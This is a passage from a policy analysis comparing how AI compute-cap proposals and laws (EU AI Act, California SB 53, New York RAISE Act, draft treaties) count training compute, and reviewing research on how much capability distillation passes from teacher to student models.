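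The definition covers merging, although the appendix does not mention it. Training any parent model differently would have changed the merged weights, so every parent's training counts. Because the graph is a set of computations, the training of a base model that two parents share should count only once.

Some exclusions keep the total from growing indefinitely. Tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input, and trial models that people discard on their own judgement do not count toward the model they keep. The total could therefore depend heavily on whether a person or a program chose the model. If a program keeps the best of ten trial models according to their test scores, a different score for any of them could have changed the result, so all ten appear to count. If an engineer looks at the models and chooses one, the other nine do not count.

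"Significant change" would also need a definition. Correcting the spelling in a million generated pages presumably does not break their link to the model that wrote them, but rewriting every page presumably does. Aguirre does not draw the line between these cases, but by default he counts a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence. He makes no exception for public data, so a developer who trained on web pages would in principle have to trace the models that wrote some of them. He treats the full tally as the true figure and accepts that practical accounting will also need good approximations.

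Aguirre's method can produce a count several times the EU's. For the hypothetical student whose EU total was 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, it would add 2 × 10^23 for the reward model and 4.5 × 10^25 for the teacher, bringing the total to about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

His example cap is also high, at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the general limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. It can still be the stricter of the two for a distilled model. For example, a student trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^27 is within Scher and colleagues' limit. Aguirre's method adds the teacher's compute, which brings the student's total to more than twice his cap. Comparing the figures of two caps is therefore misleading unless both count compute the same way.

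In Aguirre's example, the US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed the cap. Companies would later have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an international agency could lower the cap as methods improved. The same count would also affect liability. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for harm even without fault. They could avoid this by showing that their model's total was below a threshold set at least ten times lower than the cap. Even a company well below the cap might therefore need to trace which earlier models its own was derived from.

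A separate cap would bar anyone from running a model faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found no comparable provision in the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order or Britain's emerging code of practice, whose thresholds all apply to training.

### A ban on possession

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and forbids anyone, civilian or military, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use an AI system above it. The ban would cover older models above the threshold, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep running.

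A ban on possession limits how much training compute a new model can inherit from existing ones, even without a detailed counting rule. If nobody may hold or run a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, nobody can lawfully fine-tune it, merge it or use it as a teacher. A student could still learn from one or more teachers just below the threshold, but not lawfully from one trained with hundreds of times that compute. The ban would be hard to enforce because people already have copies of models whose developers released the weights.

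For models below the threshold, the draft does not specify whether to count the compute used to train a teacher, a base model or the parents of a merged model. It bases the threshold on the "compute required to develop artificial intelligence systems". A broad reading of this could include all of them, because a developer cannot distil a student without a teacher. But the treaty's article on emergencies gives the example of stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold, which suggests that Miotti had a single run in mind.

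The treaty's definition of FLOP also needs revision. It covers operations in a 32-bit format, but developers now do most large-scale training in formats of 16 bits or fewer, and the treaty provides no way to convert between them.

Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal if their developers and users followed safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence directly, so a sufficiently capable student model would be illegal even with a low compute count. But to apply that ban, a government would have to judge the model's abilities, for which the treaty uses compute as a proxy.

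### California's definitions

California and New York have both defined which computation counts toward a threshold, though no US state law in this comparison caps compute.

California's first attempt, the bill SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter forerunner of the state's current law. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

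The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It treated a fine-tuned version as a newly covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A version with less fine-tuning was a "derivative" of the original. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the bill obliged developers to take steps against downstream misuse of their models. The fine-tuning threshold therefore helped to decide who was responsible for a modified model. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the equivalent threshold determines whether anyone may make the modification.

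California's current law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

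This count adds up the operations used in successive rounds of training on the same weights. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold during the reinforcement learning.

California's definition does not mention teacher models, and a teacher's training is neither the student's original run nor a modification of an earlier version of the student. The definition does not list synthetic data generation either, so California's count is probably narrower than the EU's. Merging might qualify as a material modification, but the law refers to one original run and one preceding model, and has no rule for a model merged from several others.

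The law is also ambiguous about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. If the base model took more than 10^26 operations, the fine-tuned version also exceeds the threshold, because the original training counts towards its total. However, the duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A start-up that uses 10^22 operations for fine-tuning probably does not meet that definition, because another company carried out the original run. It would then be exempt even though its model exceeds the threshold. A ban would have to specify whether fine-tuning such a model was an offence.

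California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law applies to them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Counting the compute used to train teacher models would make these criteria harder to meet, especially when a student learns from a rival's model whose training compute is secret. But the department must also ensure that the definition reflects technical developments, which could be a reason to count that compute.

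### New York's lost distillation clause

New York did try to cover distillation in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. According to a legal alert on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' notes, the original definition of a frontier model covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost of over $5 million. Distillation meant using a larger model or its output "to train a smaller model with similar capabilities as the larger one".

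This clause gave the student its teacher's legal status rather than adding the teacher's compute to the student's. A regulator would have needed to know that the teacher was a frontier model, but not its exact training compute.

The condition about similar capabilities would have exempted a small translation program trained from a very large teacher, while a full-ancestry count could include that program under a ban. The condition also required someone to compare the two models' abilities. This is workable for duties that apply when a company releases a model, but a ban on training would require the comparison before the student existed.

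The clause applied to models distilled from a model that had itself exceeded 10^26 operations, so it apparently covered only one generation of distillation. A model distilled from one of those students would have been outside the clause unless its own training was large enough.

The cost condition would also have loosened as computing became cheaper, letting developers train larger student models before it applied. If an hour on an H100 costs $2 and the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. At $1 an hour, it buys twice as many.

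Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with a new one. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the distillation clause is gone. The new definition is almost identical to California's, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

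Cooley explains that most of the changes align New York's law with California's, so the removal may reflect a wish for matching rules more than a judgement that distilled models are harmless. The amendment also deleted the provision closest to a ban, which had barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

When the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish a safety framework. They will also have to file a disclosure statement before they build, release or run a frontier model in the state. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

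### The instruments compared

Only Aguirre's proposal both forbids training above a cap and explicitly counts the compute used to train the teacher model. The EU rule also mentions teacher models but leaves out their training compute. In the table, "silent" means the text does not mention the item, even if a court or regulator might later interpret the text to cover it.

| Instrument | Threshold | Earlier training of the same weights | Teacher's training | Training of merged models | Effect |
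|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (draft) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Not added; each run has its own limit | Silent | Silent | Forbids |
| Aguirre (proposal) | 10^27 FLOP | Counts | Counts | Not named, but counts under the definition | Forbids |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (draft) | 10^24 FLOP | Silent | Silent | Silent | Forbids, including possession and use |
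| EU AI Act and guidelines (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | Counts | Excluded | Counts | Imposes duties |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations | Counts | Silent | Silent | Imposes duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Counts | Silent; 2025 clause removed | Silent | Imposes duties |

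## How distillation passes capability to a smaller training run

Most of the counting rules in force or under discussion leave out the compute that trained a teacher model. The effect of this omission depends on how much of the teacher's ability a student model can acquire and how little training it needs. Researchers have measured both, though mostly on models far smaller than any a ban would target.

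A student model can learn from the teacher's probabilities, from text the teacher generated, or from the teacher's grades on the student's own outputs. Each method needs a different kind of access to the teacher, which limits the methods a developer can use with a competitor's model.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

To produce a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the probability of the token that came next in the text. If that token is "Canberra", the model learns to make "Canberra" more likely, but the data doesn't show that "Sydney" would have been a more sensible mistake than "banana".

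Soft labels supply that information. The teacher and the student read the same text, and at each position training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, write the loss (the quantity that training reduces) at one position as:

L = −τ² · Σₐ σₐ(z_T / τ) · log σₐ(z_S / τ)

Here z_T and z_S are the logits of the teacher and the student, σₐ converts logits into the probability of token a, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ controls how sharp the probabilities are. At τ = 1 they are unchanged, and a higher temperature flattens them so that unlikely tokens count for more. If a teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2% at τ = 1, these become about 69%, 21% and 10% at τ = 2. Flatter probabilities would otherwise produce smaller adjustments, and the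 factor τ² compensates for this.

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced this form of the method in 2015. Researchers still disagree about why it works. One explanation is that the ratios between the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information, and another is that soft labels make the training signal less noisy. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary training loss, but Busbridge and colleagues used the teacher's signal alone, at a temperature of 1, which gave the best students in their tests.

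The developer needs the teacher's probabilities at every position of the training text, which in practice usually requires the teacher's weights or its owner's cooperation. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models alongside its own much larger model, Behemoth. An early success was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, counting only the student's side of the work.

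### Learning from text the teacher wrote

The teacher can also write the training data. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, usually discards the bad answers, and trains the student on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. *SAVOR* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, credits this approach to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. Some researchers reserve the word "distillation" for soft labels, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the wider use inaccurate, but governments and companies use the wider sense when they argue about Chinese models.

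This method needs only finished answers, which a customer of a commercial model receives anyway. Each position in the text provides less information, because the student gets one token instead of a full ranking of possible tokens. But if the answers include the teacher's working, the student also trains on examples of breaking a problem into steps, checking a result and starting again after a mistake.

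Generating the training text can take a large share of the compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relies heavily on synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates that generation took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Much of the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model.

The method has a weakness called exposure bias. During training the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that its training data didn't cover.

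### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation addresses this weakness by having the student write the text and the teacher grade it. The student answers a question, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point in the answer. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student did, and lowers it for the others. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the student.

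Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the most common version of the loss. For each token that the student wrote, it is:

ℓ = log p − log q

where p is the probability the student gave that token and q is the probability the teacher gives it. If the student chose a token with a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the loss is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the loss is about −1.4 and training makes it more likely. Averaged over many attempts, ℓ equals the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

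Other versions compare the two models on several tokens at each position, or on the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues tested the student's 1, 4, 16 and 64 most likely tokens, as well as one token sampled from the student. The sampled token worked about as well as the larger sets, but using only the most likely token was clearly worse. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) also describes a version that does not need the teacher's full set of probabilities.

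One number per token is therefore enough, as long as it is the probability the teacher assigns to that token in text that another model wrote. A service that returns only finished answers does not provide these probabilities.

| What the student learns from | What training reduces | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | The difference between the two models' probabilities on existing text | Probabilities for many or all tokens at each position |
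| Text the teacher wrote | The ordinary next-token loss on that text | Finished answers |
| Grades on its own attempts | The difference between the two models' probabilities on the student's text | The probability of each token the student wrote |

Reinforcement learning also works on the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, whereas a teacher gives feedback on every token, or 5,000 pieces of feedback for a 5,000-token solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the reason on-policy distillation learns so much faster. It also describes a variant that needs no larger teacher, because the same model acts as teacher after receiving extra information, such as a worked solution. In the comparisons the guide cites, this variant took 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning to reach the same reasoning performance.

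### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of soft-label distillation they knew of. Their models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, each at several fixed compute budgets. In other experiments, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training. Teachers and students trained on different parts of the text, so a student could not benefit from seeing the same data twice.

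They measured how well each student predicted new text and fitted a formula to the results, which in outline is:

L_S = L_T + G · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's prediction error and L_T is the teacher's. The bracket shrinks as the student gets more parameters (N_S) or more training tokens (D_S). G depends on the teacher's error and on how that error compares with what the student would have reached through ordinary training. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula predicted students' errors to within about 1%, including for some models stronger than those used to fit it.

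In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's error, so two teachers with the same error should produce equally good students even if one took far more compute to train.

Whether distillation saves anything depends on which compute goes into the total. With the same approximations as in the earlier examples, the whole process takes about:

C ≈ 6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T

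The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher (which has N_T parameters) over the student's text, and to train the teacher on D_T tokens. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training on the same total compute, including or excluding the second and third terms from that total. When a suitable teacher already existed, distillation produced a better student on a modest budget. Above a certain budget, which grew with the size of the student, ordinary training did as well or better. Distillation helps a student approach the best performance possible for its size, but does not raise that limit.

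When the total included training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training worked better than distillation, except at very large compute budgets, where the two performed about equally well. Distillation saves compute when the teacher already exists, or when the compute used to train it is spread over many students and other uses.

This matters for a compute cap because strong teachers already exist, so distillation would save compute for a developer training under the cap. The saving would be largest if the count left out the teacher's compute.

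Larger students also needed better teachers. Every distilled student with 198 million parameters beat its conventionally trained equivalent, but students with 1.82 billion parameters did so only when their teachers came from the largest budget tested (10^21 FLOP). Busbridge and colleagues use the formula to project that, for students with 10 billion parameters or more and budgets of at least 10^25 FLOP, it is best to split the compute about equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Those budgets are thousands of times larger than the budgets of the runs on which the projection is based.

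A more serious limit for judging dangerous abilities is that the study's models scored close to random guessing on tests of school mathematics and general academic knowledge, largely because of the web text they trained on. Evidence about reasoning therefore has to come from other sources. The formula describes how well a student predicts text, and Busbridge and colleagues are not certain that it applies to students trained on text the teacher wrote.

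### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison is in DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained two versions of it. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It fine-tuned the other on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the same samples to train smaller students.

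The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. AIME is a competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is an easier set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
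| 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The distilled 32B model won on every test and came within about 10 points of its teacher. On AIME and MATH-500, even the distilled 7B model beat the larger model trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model early in the project and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, although a later attempt with a 7B mathematics model did better. Small models evidently struggle to discover by trial and error some methods that they can learn from R1's solutions.

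The training took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the samples totaled about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32B model on them once takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 1/5,000 of R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and less than a tenth of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require approval.

However, the figure leaves out the pre-training of Qwen2.5-32B, which the distillation depended on. Training on R1's text got an already capable base model to reason at length. The experiment does not show that 10^21 FLOP of distillation could do the same for a model trained from scratch.

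Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the GPU time used by distillation and reinforcement learning. Alibaba put only its largest models through four-stage post-training. It distilled six smaller models, first on text from a larger Qwen3 model and then on their own outputs (on-policy), with the larger model's probabilities as the target. In a test with the 8B model, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both started from a checkpoint already trained on the larger model's text. Distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920.

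Distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the chip time. It also raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed, which suggests that the student had learned to solve more problems, beyond becoming more consistent on those it could already solve. The GPU-hours cover only the last stage of training for one small model and leave out the work of making the teacher good at mathematics.

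*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a modified on-policy method that used an 8B teacher to raise a 1.7B model's AIME 2024 score from 10% to above 41% within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning had reached only about 25% at that point, and 35% after 240 updates. Li and colleagues note that Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 also use on-policy distillation, so the technique was in use well beyond research papers by early 2026.

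### When a stronger teacher does not help

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a small student to reproduce, until the student can no longer benefit. The gap depends on how well each model can learn, which is determined by its training as well as its size.

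On-policy distillation can fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues took a 1.5B student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and tried two teachers. The first was a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. The second was a 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 in the same way as the student. The student learned nothing from it, although it was slightly better at mathematics than the first teacher.

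They then reversed the experiment, using the 1.5B model trained with reinforcement learning as the student. When it learned from the 7B model, which scored slightly higher, its score fell to roughly what it had been before reinforcement learning. The effect was almost exactly the same when the teacher was the student's own checkpoint from before that training.

Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must have learned something missing from the student's training, which a higher score does not guarantee. The two models must also approach problems similarly enough for the teacher's grades to be useful. The overlap between the tokens that each model considered most likely rose from about 72% to over 91% in successful runs but barely changed in failed ones. A poor match can sometimes be fixed. When Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on 200,000 answers from its teacher, the on-policy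 stage that followed worked much better.

A teacher's compute is a poor guide to how much capability its student gains, which complicates a counting rule. The 7B teacher came from a larger model than the 1.5B teacher did, but passed on less.

### Students that pass their teachers

A distilled student usually performs somewhat worse than its teacher, but it can sometimes do better. In the Apple experiments, students larger than their teachers sometimes predicted text better than the teachers did, but only when the distillation data was limited. With enough data, the students copied their teachers more closely, including their errors, and their performance fell back to the teachers' level.

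A small student can also outperform its teacher, at least on a narrow task. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* tested models on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The teacher, an 8B model trained on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, solved 64.5% of them. A 0.6B student trained with the modified method solved more. With standard on-policy distillation, the same student improved at first, but its performance collapsed midway through training and it finished below the teacher.

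Several groups are now trying to make this happen deliberately. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a method meant to push a student further in the direction of the teacher's training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses checkpoints of a weaker teacher from before and after reinforcement learning to try to improve a stronger student. If such methods work broadly, a developer could do the compute-intensive trial and error on a small model and pass the benefit to a large one.

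A student model can also surpass its teacher by continuing to train without it. To isolate the effect of distillation, DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, but it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

### How much distillation explains China's small gap

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are close behind the best closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The gap is surprisingly small given how much less compute Chinese developers have. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

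In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, according to an unnamed US official cited by Reuters in November. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

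These statements are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Knowing that a company collected a great deal of text from an American model is not enough to determine how good its own model would have been without that text, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models, and alleged at least 10 million exchanges in MiniMax's case. Epoch AI's analysis from April 2026 gives rough estimates of the data and compute involved. At about 10,000 tokens each, the alleged MiniMax exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on all of it would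 take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is little by the standards of a leading developer.

To estimate how much compute distillation saves, Epoch AI compared R1's students with other Qwen2.5 models. On MATH, the students matched models that would have needed orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, but on GPQA Diamond the difference was only several-fold. The two results differ too much for either to be a good guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from AllenAI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models behind them, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

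Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It considers distillation the most convincing explanation it examined for how developers with little compute keep up.

The competing accounts in Reuters can therefore be reconciled, because distillation can be the largest single factor and still leave much of the gap to be explained by others. Chinese developers also learn from published research, hire well and invent methods, some of which American companies have adopted. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, which shows how quickly a method can spread once others know that it works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if copying a competitor's outputs were enough.

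Limited access to teacher models also limits how much of the gap distillation can explain. Both the Qwen3 result and the strongest results of 2026 used on-policy distillation from a teacher whose probabilities the developer could read. A company that can only buy answers from a closed model has to rely on text, which teaches less per token. It also has to wait for its competitor to release a model, and the competitor may keep its strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers. Distillation from closed models can therefore help a developer stay close behind its competitors, but it is a poor way to overtake them.

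### What a small run can and cannot inherit

Early studies suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mainly answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters judged the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had picked up its confident style without its accuracy. On benchmark tasks that the data did not cover well, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

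That conclusion no longer holds for mathematics and programming. The models distilled from R1 learned from more than 25 times as much text, which contained long worked solutions, and they started from better base models. They improved on problems with checkable answers, where style does not raise the score.

The narrower finding, that gains depend on what the data covers, has held up better. Factual knowledge transfers poorly. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall, and R1's students show a similar pattern. The 1.5B student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500, but it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning and where guessing among the four options would score 25%. A few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a method for solving problems, but they contain only a small part of what the teacher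 knows, and a small student has less room to store facts.

The method also works less well on long tasks. Li and colleagues had a student begin solving mathematics problems and then let the teacher take over. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points, because the teacher was continuing a line of reasoning unlike any it would have produced itself. The teacher's grades become less useful for the same reason. Allowing the student to write answers of 10,000 tokens or more brought no further benefit and sometimes caused training to collapse. Li and colleagues doubt that the method will extend easily to AI agents, which may work through hundreds of steps.

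Lambert adds that reasoning well in many different settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek likewise concluded that, although distillation is economical, going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

How much a small run can inherit depends heavily on the breadth of the capability. For a narrow skill with checkable answers, a strong base model can close most of the performance gap with its teacher using less than a thousandth of the teacher's compute. For broad ability, the reduction in compute is closer to several-fold, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of capabilities. If the reduction is fivefold, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP under a cap could perform like a model trained without distillation using 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

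The five-fold figure is an illustration based on models from 2025 and early 2026. Nobody has measured how well a student can learn the abilities that most worry supporters of a ban, such as carrying out long projects or doing original research without help. The evidence so far suggests these abilities would be among the hardest to pass on. But on-policy methods are improving quickly, and the developers with the strongest teachers have full access to them.

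## Whether the teacher's compute should count

If distillation lets a student perform like a model trained with several times as much compute, a cap that ignores the teacher's compute allows more capable models than one would expect from the limit. The obvious correction is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. There are several ways to do this, and the choice affects which students are legal.

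### Five rules applied to one student

The people drafting a cap could choose any of these rules:

- Count nothing from the teacher.
- Count only the computation the teacher performs to write training data or produce soft labels (an output count).
- Count all of the teacher's training as well (a full-ancestry count).
- Count a share of the teacher's training (a shared count).
- Forbid anyone to train a student on a model above the cap, whatever the student's own total (a student ban).

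Most of these have real counterparts. *Measuring Training Compute*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, gives counting advice that covers discarded versions of a model and repeated calculations but does not mention teachers. The EU uses an output count for private data, and Aguirre proposes a full-ancestry count. The clause that New York deleted resembled a student ban, but it imposed duties and did not prohibit anything. None of the instruments compared earlier uses a shared count.

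To see how far the rules diverge, suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP. A teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each token. A company trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

If the teacher wrote one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, the writing took:

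2 × (10^11) × (10^12) = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

If the teacher instead supplied soft labels for all 15 trillion tokens, it used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to process them.

| Rule | Student's total in FLOP | Legal under a cap of 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Output count, one trillion tokens of text | 9.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Output count, soft labels for all the text | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
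| Full-ancestry count | 2.0 × 10^26 | No, by a factor of about 200 |
| Shared count | Depends on the divisor | Depends on the divisor |
| Student ban | Not needed | No, because the teacher is above the cap |

The student trained on the teacher's text only narrowly passes the output count. The total would reach the cap once the teacher had generated 1.4 trillion tokens. If the rule counted discarded text, as the EU's does, the student would be illegal if the company discarded more than about 29% of the teacher's output.

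The result also depends on the level of the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds four that cap training compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. With a cap of 10^25, the soft-label student is under the limit by the output count but still over it by the full-ancestry count. With a cap of 10^27, the student is legal under every counting rule, because even its teacher is legal.

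If the teacher's training alone exceeds the cap, a student ban and a full-ancestry count both prohibit the student. The two rules can give different results for smaller teachers. If the teacher took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a student ban would allow the 8-billion-parameter student, but a full-ancestry count would prohibit it because the total would be at least 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Like New York's clause, a student ban does not require an exact figure for the teacher's compute. However, its drafters would have to decide how much of a large model's text another model can train on before it counts as a student. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the threshold should presumably fall somewhere between a single paragraph and a trillion tokens.

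### Dividing the teacher's training

Dividing the teacher's training compute among its uses seems like a fair compromise. A large teacher usually serves customers and may also train several students, so adding all of its training compute to each student's total counts the same run many times.

In the example, though, the share has to be tiny for the student to pass. Its own training and the teacher's writing leave only 8 × 10^22 FLOP under the cap, so the rule would have to divide the teacher's 2 × 10^26 by at least 2,500. Here are some divisors a drafter might consider, with invented figures for how much people use the teacher:

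| How the rule divides the teacher's training | Student's share | Student's total | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among 20 students | 1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| By the teacher's part of the student's text (1 of 15 trillion tokens) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | No |
| By the student's part of everything the teacher has written (1 of 1,000 trillion tokens) | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | No |
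| The same, after more use by customers (1 of 5,000 trillion tokens) | 4 × 10^22 | 9.6 × 10^23 | Yes |

The last two rows use the same divisor at different times. The student becomes legal because customers kept using the teacher, although the student has not changed. An inspector who must approve the run in advance cannot know how much the teacher will eventually generate or how many students it will be used to train.

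Dividing the teacher's compute among its students also makes more sense for allocating costs than for measuring what each student learns. If twenty companies split the cost of a teacher equally, each pays a twentieth, but each company's student can still learn as much as if it were the teacher's only student.

### Why count the teacher at all

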